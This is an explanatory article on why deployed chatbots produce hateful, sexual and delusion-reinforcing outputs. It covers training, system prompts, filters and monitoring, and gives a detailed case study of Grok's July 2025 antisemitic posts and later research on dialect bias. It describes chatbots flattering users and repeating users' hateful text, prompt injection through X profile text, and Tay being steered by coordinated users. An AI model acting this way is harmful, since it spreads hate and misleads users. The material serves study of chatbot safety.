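# Why deployed chatbots still produce hateful, sexual and delusion-reinforcing outputs

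## How companies try to control what a chatbot says

A deployed chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok, is a language model that a company offers to the public together with its instructions, filters and interface. The model first learns to predict text from a huge amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and at that stage it will continue a racist tirade about as readily as a recipe. Companies then train it to act as a helpful assistant and add further safeguards. Alignment is the general aim of making a model do what its developers intend and avoid what they forbid. Controllability is a narrower term for how reliably developers can keep a chatbot's outputs within the limits they set, across all the inputs it receives in use.

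Hateful output attacks or demeans people for their race, religion or a similar trait. Sexual output covers erotic text, sexual role-play and sexualised images. Delusion-reinforcing output confirms or builds on a false belief that a user holds firmly despite the evidence, often while mentally ill.

A reader can often recognise hate or sexual content from one message because it contains a slur or an explicit description. Whether sexual content breaks a rule, however, may still depend on the user's age or on whether a real person in a picture agreed to it. Delusion reinforcement is harder to spot because it depends on context, meaning all the text a model takes into account when it writes its next reply, including earlier messages. "You're right, they are watching you" is harmless in a spy story but dangerous for someone in a psychotic episode. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in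 sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample exchange that picks up after "many earlier messages", with a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply OpenAI wants takes the fear seriously and states plainly that no aircraft can do this.

### Choosing the training text

Companies can intervene earliest by filtering the text a model learns from. Beam's developers filtered sexual material out of the language model's training text, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI uses automatic classifiers to reduce harmful material in its training text, including sexual content involving minors, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Most developers do less, and the simple filters they use on web addresses and profanity remove only a small amount of harmful text, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During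 Pretraining?* (2026).

Filtering training data can greatly weaken a capability, meaning a task a model can do, whether or not it behaves as intended. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical material at the level of word fragments and found that the method worked better on larger models. Their largest models lost as much medical ability as if training had been slowed 7,000-fold.

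Filtering training data seems to work less well against hateful outputs than against dangerous biological knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text related to biological threats still lacked that knowledge after deliberate tampering. The paper also discusses two other groups that filtered out toxic text. After safety training, their models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered text. One hypothesis is that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. This seems plausible, since an insult takes no specialist knowledge. Filtering is even less suited to preventing delusion reinforcement, which draws on agreement and encouragement that no developer could sensibly remove from the training data.

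### Safety training

Safety training is the part of training meant to make a model decline or avoid harmful outputs. In its simplest form, people write good replies to difficult prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Beam's developers went further by training a separate model on safety data alone and using it as one of two teachers for the final model.

Safety training can change a chatbot's behaviour substantially when developers target a specific problem. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal replies. On a deliberately hard set of mental health conversations, OpenAI's own automated grading found that the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. Over the same update, the score for threatening hate rose only from 0.780 to 0.791, as OpenAI reported in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card (the safety document a company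 publishes with a model). Clinicians who compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, found a smaller improvement in mental health replies, with 39% fewer undesired ones. They agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so part of the difficulty is that experts do not share a single standard for the right reply.

The training also has to work throughout a conversation. Anthropic's policy experts reviewed Claude Fable 5.1 for the company's *System Card* (2026) and found that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. They also found it slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist persona when the user presented the request as an academic exercise.

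### Preference training

Preference training pushes a model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. Raters compare pairs of replies, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The chatbot's model then practises writing replies that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets out the objective. In simplified notation, training looks for the model $\pi$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

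$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\,\big]$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the overall score of the model being trained, $\pi$. A prompt from the training collection is $x$, the model's reply is $y$, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability of that reply to that prompt. The reward model's score is $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and replies. $\pi_0$ is the starting model, usually one already trained on written examples. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. For each prompt, it is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x))$ over the new model's replies, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement counts against the reward.

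The penalty is needed because reward models make mistakes. Without it, the chatbot can learn to give worthless replies that score highly, including nonsense. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls this failure reward overoptimization. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, used the same kind of penalty for the same reason.

The penalty has a cost for control, though. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of each reply would be proportional to

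$$\pi_0(y|x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the score is finite and $\beta$ is above zero, a reply that was possible at the start never reaches probability zero, so preference training makes bad replies rarer but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the starting model gives an abusive reply one time in a thousand, and the reward model scores it 7 points below every alternative. The abusive reply falls to about one in 1.1 million with $\beta = 1$, but only to about one in 33,000 with $\beta = 2$. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the optimum.

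The penalty also does little when the raters' preferences are the problem. People like to hear that they are right, and a reward model that learns this will favour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. A flattering reply can be fluent and quite close to what the starting model would have written.

### The system prompt

After training, a company can still guide a chatbot with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. Anthropic measured the effect by testing Fable 5.1 with and without its system prompt. On single harmful requests, the prompt raised the share of harmless replies from 94.67% to 99.53%, cutting failures by a factor of about eleven. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, appropriate behaviour rose from 60% to 94%, although the margin of error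 on the lower figure is 14 points. Refusals of innocent requests also rose, but only from zero to 0.34%.

A company can rewrite a chatbot's system prompt without retraining the model, so prompt changes are a natural way to make quick repairs. Anthropic used one in June 2026, when the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models did worse than their predecessors on some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Such a repair doesn't change the model itself, so outside developers who use the model without the company's system prompt don't get the fix unless they write similar instructions themselves. A prompt change can also quickly make a chatbot's behaviour worse.

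### Output filters and product rules

An output filter is a separate program that checks a reply or image before the user sees it. Filters let a company release a model even if it behaves worse than the one it replaces. In August 2026, an updated GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.914 on OpenAI's hard cases for sexual content, compared with 0.970 for the model it replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) reports that the company released the update with an additional block outside the model, intended to keep graphic erotic content from users.

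Filters do worse where the harm is rare and depends on context. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, a detector that caught 99% of such messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would find 99 of the 100 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A company that blocked every flagged conversation would cut off roughly a hundred people for each one it meant to protect, so it has to respond more gently. OpenAI reroutes sensitive conversations to safer models and reminds people to take breaks during long sessions.

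Companies set rules for who may use their chatbots and what each user may do with them. Anthropic limits its consumer chatbot to adults. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI estimates users' ages, trains the model to avoid romantic role-play with those it believes are under 18, and restricts sexual content further for them. These protections work for a teenager only if OpenAI correctly identifies the user as under 18.

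### Monitoring, and why control is a matter of rates

Companies also measure what their chatbots produce after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports rates of rule-breaking replies for four successive OpenAI models between August 2025 and March 2026. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies, labelled samples of real ChatGPT conversations. The table shows how many replies per 100,000 the judge marked as breaking OpenAI's rules.

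| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The figures cover only the "Thinking" versions of these models and only users who let OpenAI use their data, and the judge model makes errors. Still, they are far better evidence about ordinary use than a test of hand-picked hard cases. Within about seven months, the hate rate more than tripled, then halved, then doubled.

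OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to forecast how often a new model will produce disallowed content. Before release, researchers replayed old conversations and had the new model write the last reply. The forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half. The exception was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which the researchers expected to fall but which rose by two thirds. According to the paper, the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a million-conversation test.

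That floor matters because of scale. Take a purely hypothetical chatbot that sends a billion replies a day, of which one in a million is bad:

$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000 \text{ bad replies a day}$$

By most engineering standards, a chatbot that gives one unacceptable reply in a million is very well controlled, but at a billion replies a day it would still produce a thousand of them daily. ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion user messages a day, according to OpenAI (2025). If each message drew one reply and GPT-5.4's measured hate rate applied to all of them, which it may well not, the judge would flag about 975,000 replies a day.

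A small percentage of users can also be a large number of people. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated to be 560,000 people. This is an estimate of how many people might be vulnerable to a bad reply, not how many bad replies chatbots gave.

A single bad output is weak evidence about how well a company can control its chatbot, because it shows only that the rate of bad outputs is above zero. A jump in that rate after an update, or a failure that ordinary users can reproduce at will, is much stronger evidence.

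### Four causes of a bad output

It also matters why the output appeared, and there are four causes worth keeping apart.

Companies allow some of the outputs that critics object to. OpenAI bans romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18, so the same conversation with an adult may not break any rule. Critics may fault the company's judgement in allowing an output, but the output doesn't show whether the company can control its model. The distinction is less clear when a company forbids an output but knowingly tolerates some of it. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would raise forbidden sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, judged the rate acceptable and released the model.

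Training sometimes fails to remove an unwanted behaviour, which then appears in ordinary use. Fable 5.1, for example, would decline to name a drug dose but then give practical details about injecting.

Changing a chatbot's model, training reward or instructions can also bring back behavior that was under control. Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, days after xAI altered its system prompt, and an April 2025 update to ChatGPT made the chatbot flatter its users.

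Sometimes users deliberately sought harmful output. Average rates are a poor guide to what a determined user can get, because that user can keep trying. If an attack works one time in a thousand, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

The classic case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested the system, and its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce already had about 40 million users. Within hours, Tay was repeating users' racist remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blames a coordinated attack by some users but also admits "a critical oversight" in preparing for it.

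## Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

Elon Musk now owns Twitter, where Tay failed, and has renamed it X. His company xAI runs a chatbot there called Grok. Any user can get a public reply from Grok by typing "@grok" in a post. On 8 July 2025, many of these replies were antisemitic. Grok praised Hitler, repeated conspiracy theories about Jews and called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. xAI switched the replies off that afternoon.

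xAI blamed a software update that had been live for about 16 hours, and it named the exact instructions that it held responsible. It also said that the cause was independent of the language model underneath. The first part of this explanation holds up fairly well. The second part is much more doubtful.

### Two changes within a few days

On Friday 4 July, Musk posted, "We have improved @Grok significantly" (CBS News). Over the weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Fortune (2025) dated the change to Monday and reported that xAI also told Grok to assume that viewpoints taken from the media are biased. xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since May, so the new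 lines were public. When the antisemitic posts appeared, reporters pointed to the "politically incorrect" line, and xAI deleted it on Tuesday 8 July.

xAI's own explanation, which it posted at the end of that week, concerns a different change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces most of the text. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code that runs before the model writes anything. The update revived an old set of instructions and attached it to the text the model received. xAI then ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see which ones matter, and traced the bad replies to three instructions:

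- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post already contains.

The old wording closely resembles the new line in the published prompt, so the two changes are easy to confuse. The timing supports xAI's account. The published line had been in place since the weekend, or since Monday according to Fortune, but the surge of antisemitic replies came on Tuesday, within hours of the code update.

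The published line also seems to have had a milder effect of its own that xAI wanted. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that The New York Times put political questions to Grok as its prompts changed. Once the prompt called for "politically incorrect" answers, Grok told the newspaper that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. The Decoder also reported that xAI had removed the permission from Grok 3's prompt, but that after the scandal the prompt for its next model, Grok 4, still allowed well-supported "politically incorrect statements". xAI evidently didn't think the permission was the main problem. It may still have contributed, since both sets of instructions were in force for part of 8 July.

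xAI chose to make Grok blunter and less deferential to the press. It did not intend Grok to praise Hitler, and it apologised for the "horrific behavior". But the choice and the failure are connected, because a company that wants its chatbot to be willing to offend people has less room for error than one that wants it to be bland.

### The 16 hours and the repair

One of the threads began with an X account named "Cindy Steinberg", which had posted inflammatory comments about deaths in the Texas floods. Users responded with a lot of antisemitic abuse, which Grok apparently absorbed, according to Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). A post quoted in PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025) described Grok as praising Hitler and naming Jews as the people behind "anti-White hate". KEYT, a California broadcaster,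 reported that Grok also repeated white nationalist talking points.

xAI says it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. It disabled Grok's public account at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, at least three hours later. For a while afterwards Grok answered with images only, or not at all. Its private chat tab stayed open throughout.

That evening xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The Decoder noted that the company didn't specify the new measures. xAI's wording suggests that until then it had no output filter on Grok's public posts, or at least none that could recognise praise for Hitler. This is surprising, given that Microsoft had fitted Tay with filters nine years earlier.

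xAI's main repair was to delete the old instructions. It then simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies to confirm the problem was gone. It also said it had restructured the system, added monitoring and pre-release checks, and would publish the new prompt. It did not report the number of bad replies or their rate before or after the fix. Still, the bad replies clearly jumped after the update, and xAI must have been able to reproduce the failure in order to trace it to particular lines.

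According to Maginative, Poland also complained to the European Commission about Grok's offensive comments on Polish politicians, and Turkey blocked some Grok content after it insulted President Erdogan.

### From a hostile thread to a hateful reply

When someone tags Grok, xAI's software assembles a context that includes the system prompt, any added instructions, the posts in the thread and the user's request. Developers label each part, but the model processes them all as one long sequence, so it has to learn in training which parts to follow as instructions.

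The model then writes its reply a fragment at a time, favouring fragments that are likely given all the text before them. An instruction to reflect the tone of the post is harmless in a thread about gardening, but in a thread full of antisemitic abuse it amounts to an instruction to be abusive and antisemitic. Telling the model to reply like a human makes this worse, because the humans in that thread are abusive and a calm correction sounds like a chatbot. The line about offending people also weakens one of the remaining reasons for restraint.

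The instruction not to repeat the original post may have mattered more than it seems. A model that has to match a hateful post without restating it has to add something, which could easily be worse. This is a guess about the mechanism, but xAI did include that instruction among the three lines it blamed. xAI said the instructions made Grok "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings" and prioritize earlier posts in a thread over responding responsibly or refusing.

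Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread. If another user tags Grok later in the thread, the model may receive its earlier reply as context, so one bad answer can make another more likely. Publicity also attracts people who want to provoke similar replies, and xAI cited "increased abusive usage" as its reason for switching Grok off.

X has many hostile threads. The Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group, examined 12 hours of posts containing the word "Jew" and classed nearly three-quarters as antisemitic (Ben-David, 2026, *Nearly three-quarters of daily X posts mentioning Jews were antisemitic*). The figure comes from a year after the incident and depends on the group's own definition of antisemitism. Even if the true share were half as large, a chatbot told to match the tone of posts mentioning Jews would often match an antisemitic one.

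A simple model shows how the instructions and the thread could combine. Suppose each multiplies the odds of a hateful reply:

$$O = O_0 \times m_I \times m_T$$

Here $O_0$ is the odds of a hateful reply in an ordinary thread with ordinary instructions, $m_I$ is the effect of the added instructions, $m_T$ is the effect of a hostile thread, and $O$ is the resulting odds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that $O_0$ is one in a million, the instructions multiply it by 50 and the thread multiplies it by 200. The instructions alone would then produce a hateful reply about once in 20,000 attempts, a hostile thread alone about once in 5,000, and the two together about once in 100. Real effects may not multiply so neatly, but a company that tested its instructions on friendly threads could easily miss this kind of failure.

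The starting odds, $O_0$, matter just as much. If better safety training had lowered them to one in a billion, the same instructions in the same thread would have produced a hateful reply about once in 100,000 attempts.

### Was the language model at fault?

xAI's case rests on its ablations and on the timing. Grok's public replies got dramatically worse after the code update, and by xAI's account they recovered once it removed the added lines. This is good evidence that the lines were necessary for the outburst. It doesn't clear the model, because xAI described changing the instructions while keeping the model the same. An experiment like that can't show whether a different model would have refused.

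Company statements from the same week are also hard to reconcile with the claim. On 8 July xAI thanked users for helping it to "update the model where training could be improved". On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". How readily a chatbot goes along with users depends heavily on its training. On 13 July, the day after the full explanation appeared, Musk complained about the text that models learn from, saying that the internet holds a vast amount of left-wing writing, much less right-wing writing and not much in between.

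From the start, critics put more weight on Grok's training. Czopek (2025) concluded in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's training, the material it aggregates and xAI's instructions on how to respond had likely all played a role. Grok learns partly from X posts, and Musk had called for "politically incorrect" material to train it on. Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford’* mentions reports that the outburst was caused by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. This is possible in principle, since training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model broadly hostile, but the critics have no direct evidence that it happened here.

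The best argument against xAI's explanation is that some of the antisemitic replies were unprompted, as Engadget and The Decoder both reported. However, "unprompted" could mean two things. If a user asked Grok an innocent question beneath a string of antisemitic posts, xAI's explanation still applies, because the hate was already in the thread. If the whole thread was innocent, the hate must have come from somewhere else, most plausibly from training or a web search. The published reports don't include the full context of each reply, so readers can't tell which of these happened.

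xAI could settle much of this with records it presumably has. It could publish the complete context for a random sample of the hateful replies and show how many came from threads with no hate in them. Posts from before 11 p.m. on 7 July would help too, because a cluster of antisemitic replies before the update would be hard to blame on the update.

In the most direct test, researchers would run the same threads, with and without the three lines, through the July version of Grok, an earlier version and several competitors' models. If the lines made every model produce hateful replies, xAI's explanation would be largely right. If they did so only in the July Grok, the lines would look more like a trigger for a weakness in that model. Outsiders could run part of this experiment with the published wording, but they would need xAI's help to get the July model and the exact context.

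xAI called the old instructions deprecated, so Grok had presumably used them before. One of them told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", which closely matches Fortune's description of the prompt from two months before the incident. If Grok had previously used all three of the lines blamed for the posts without praising Hitler, something else must have changed by July. The obvious candidate would be whatever Musk meant by a significant improvement on 4 July.

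On the present evidence, the added instructions probably triggered the antisemitic posts, and the model's training probably made them worse. A well-trained assistant should not have praised Hitler in response to three tactless sentences of instructions and an ugly thread.

### Other incidents before and after

xAI had already lost control of Grok's text twice that year. In February 2025 Grok briefly had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone, according to a February report in Fortune (2025).

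The second episode began in the early hours of 14 May, when someone altered the prompt again and Grok started inserting the "white genocide" conspiracy theory about South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI called the change unauthorised, said it broke internal guidelines and restored the old prompt. Around the same time, Grok also generated replies that cast doubt on the accepted figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, which xAI later attributed to the same change.

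In February, and probably in May, the model did roughly what its instructions told it to do. The problem was who could write them. After the May incident, xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without authorisation, to monitor Grok constantly and to publish its prompts. Less than eight weeks later, a code update brought back the old instructions. Publishing the prompt couldn't have helped much if the harmful text was added outside it.

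Prompts strongly influence a chatbot's answers but don't fully determine them. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions in the New York Times test, especially on government and the economy, but Grok still leaned left on social questions such as abortion and discrimination. Some of its political leanings evidently came from training and persisted despite the new instructions, which is another reason to suspect that the model itself played a part in the events of 8 July.

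Within days, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" again, this time because of web searches. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found viral jokes about the incident and answered "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for the views of xAI or Musk. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded xAI's explanation and its fix, a new line in the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of past versions. This failure was much smaller than the first, but it shows that a bad output can recur after a fix if it has spread online.

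In a later episode, Grok praised Musk excessively, rating his genius above Isaac Newton's. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had worded their questions to get such answers, according to PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best*.

In August 2026, users found another way to make Grok post inflammatory text. They put the text in their X profiles, and Grok repeated it in public, including false accusations against Musk, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). When users asked for an explanation, Grok attributed the posts to prompt injection, in which someone plants text where a model will read it to try to steer what the model writes. A chatbot's account of its own errors is weak evidence, since the model can write a plausible explanation without any record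 of what went wrong, but this one fits the reported events. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), which relays a report by the website Futurism, also describes users getting Grok to repeat claims they had written into their profiles.

Although the August users attacked Grok deliberately, in August, as in July 2025, Grok repeated strangers' text from its context in a public post under its own name. xAI had removed three instructions that made this more likely, but it hadn't solved the general problem of getting the model to read users' text without adopting it.

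### How Grok compares with other chatbots

The largest published comparison is *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. ADL researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025, after xAI had repaired Grok. They tested the models on "anti-Jewish" claims such as Holocaust denial, "anti-Zionist" claims, and extremist claims from across the political spectrum. For each category, they used survey questions, open-ended requests, multi-step conversations, document summaries and images. Human and AI evaluators graded the replies from 0 to 100.

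Particle's *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* lists the overall scores, and Gizmodo names the versions of every model except Grok.

| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | 57 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 49 |
| Llama 4 | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

Outside the survey questions, the top marks went to replies that warned the user that a prompt was harmful and explained why, according to Digitpatrox's *Grok is the most antisemitic chatbot according to the ADL*, a repost of an article from The Verge. A chatbot that neutrally summarised a hateful document would lose marks without adding any hate of its own, so Grok's score of 21 does not mean that 79% of its replies were hateful. Some of the prompts also asked directly for harmful content, such as talking points in favour of an extremist document. Such requests are hard to reconcile with ADL's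 statement that it designed the tests to reflect average users and not bad actors.

The definitions are also open to dispute. ADL classed the statement that Israel is an illegal creation of the United Nations as anti-Zionist material that a chatbot should counter. Other Jewish groups and some of ADL's own staff have criticised its stance on anti-Zionism. The extremist category included a defence of arson against polluting companies, so the overall score measures much more than antisemitism. Grok's last place depends little, if at all, on the mix of categories, since it scored below 35 in all three. Claude scored 90 on anti-Jewish material and 62 on extremist material, which was still the highest score in that category.

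Grok's results varied widely with the format. On survey questions it handled anti-Jewish statements perfectly and anti-Zionist ones almost perfectly. But it scored zero on 5 of the 15 combinations of material and format, and ADL called its performance on document summaries a "complete failure". So Grok could usually reject an antisemitic claim when asked for its view, but it went along with the same sort of claim when it was part of a task. This looks a lot like the problem Musk described when he called Grok "too compliant", and it appeared in tests weeks or months after xAI had deleted the three lines. It is probably the best public evidence that the model itself was part of the problem in July, although xAI may have changed the model in between.

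DeepSeek also produced antisemitic material. It refused to write talking points for Holocaust denial but wrote some about the supposedly underappreciated role of Jewish financial networks in America. The six models did worst, on average, at summarising documents.

In March 2026, during a war between the United States and Iran, ADL ran a smaller test in English and Persian, collecting 800 replies to eight questions from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. All four were worse at rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL*. When asked in Persian whether American behaviour had been "Jewlike", a derogatory term in that language, the chatbots mostly treated it as an ordinary political science question. Grok cited X users as sources, including a *Star Trek* fan account and one that appeared to impersonate the Ayatollah.

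The 800 replies were split across four chatbots, eight questions and two languages, so each combination had only about a dozen answers. Several of the questions also concerned contested claims about a war still under way. But the gap between languages appeared in every chatbot, so it is hard to attribute to chance. It suggests that safety training in English transfers only partly to other languages.

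Open hatred is also the easiest kind of prejudice to notice. *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (Jeffay, 2026) reports that Israeli researchers found popular chatbots tend to associate Jewish people with privilege and dominance and less with warmth. A filter that catches every mention of Hitler would not catch these associations.

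## Racial bias that remained after safety training

A chatbot can also treat people differently by race without writing anything hateful. Explicit bias appears when a prompt names a group, for example if a model asked about Black people says they are lazy. Implicit bias appears when a prompt only hints at the group, for example if a model suggests worse jobs for someone whose writing sounds Black. These terms come from psychology, but *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) cautions that for a language model they describe how researchers ask the question and imply nothing about conscious or unconscious thought.

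*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training can reduce open bias and leave hidden bias in place.

### One message in two dialects

Linguists sometimes play people recordings in two dialects and ask what each speaker is like. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method for language models, using prompts that never mention race. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak, and a translation of each tweet into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation changes "I be" to "I am".

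The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives. For an adjective $x$, the score is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid a_i)}{P(x \mid s_i)}$$

Here $a_i$ is a prompt containing the $i$-th tweet in African American English, $s_i$ is the same prompt with the standard version, and $n$ is the number of pairs. $P(x \mid a_i)$ is the probability that the model continues $a_i$ with $x$. A positive score means the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English than with the standard version.

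Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the dream tweet in African American English and 0.2% after the standard version. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. If a second pair of tweets gives equal probabilities, its logarithm is zero and the average for the two pairs is 0.35. The researchers averaged over all the pairs, and also over several wordings of the prompt because small changes in wording can shift a model's answers.

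Three of the older models tested linked the dialect most strongly with adjectives that included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Americans had picked the same three words among their top five for Black people in surveys published in 1933 and 1951. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained with human feedback. Their top adjectives were all positive, such as "brilliant", when the prompt named Black people, but all negative when the prompt contained only the dialect.

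### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

The same method works with occupations instead of adjectives. The average score was −0.046, so a typical job was about 4.5% less probable after the dialect version (if the logarithm is natural). That gap is small, but occupations more strongly linked to African American English tended to have lower prestige. Psychologist, professor and economist were among the jobs with the weakest links to the dialect, while cook, soldier and guard were among those with the strongest.

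The researchers also staged hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet supposedly written by the defendant. For an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

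A general tendency to mark down anything that looks like bad spelling or a regional dialect did not account for the results. Hofmann and colleagues tested these two explanations with deliberately garbled text and with Appalachian English.

### What larger models and human feedback changed

Larger models predicted text in African American English better and showed less open bias but more hidden bias. The researchers tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. In the table, "strength" measures how much more the model favours the stereotypes from the 1933 survey than other adjectives. "Favourability" is the rating of the top five adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

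| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open bias: strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Open bias: favourability | 0.221 | 1.047 |
| Hidden bias: strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Hidden bias: favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 |

Both measures of open bias improved by more than chance would explain, but neither measure of hidden bias changed significantly. This comparison supports the claim that training with human feedback widened the gap between open and hidden bias by reducing only open bias. It doesn't support the description, in the paper's discussion, of models with human feedback as having stronger hidden prejudice.

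### Word associations and German dialects

A second line of research, published in the journal PNAS in 2025, is based on a psychological test of how quickly people pair words. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first confirmed that GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. On questions without enough information to answer, such as which of two people had been lazy at work, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

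The researchers then gave the model a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and told it to write "black" or "white" after each one. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. The bias score is the share of "white" words that are pleasant plus the share of "black" words that are unpleasant, minus one. GPT-4 scored 1 in this example, the maximum; an even split would score 0. Across eight models, the researchers found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

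The bias also appeared in decisions. When GPT-4 had to assign the jobs of executive and secretary to a Black candidate and a white candidate, it more often made the white candidate the executive. It was less biased when it considered one candidate at a time.

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, studied dialect bias outside the United States and separately from race. They paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven German dialects with standard German versions and tested ten models. In one task, a model had to send one writer to a recruitment stall for psychiatrists and the other to a stall for farmworkers. On decisions about education, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means it made the stereotyped choice about 95 times in 100. Garbled standard German produced less bias than real dialect on nearly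 every trait.

Bui and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt usually made bias worse, whereas naming Black people in the American experiments had made the models' associations more positive. The most likely explanation is that developers trained their models to be careful about race but did little or nothing about Bavarian. If so, even open bias remains when developers haven't trained models against it.

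### Do newer models still do it?

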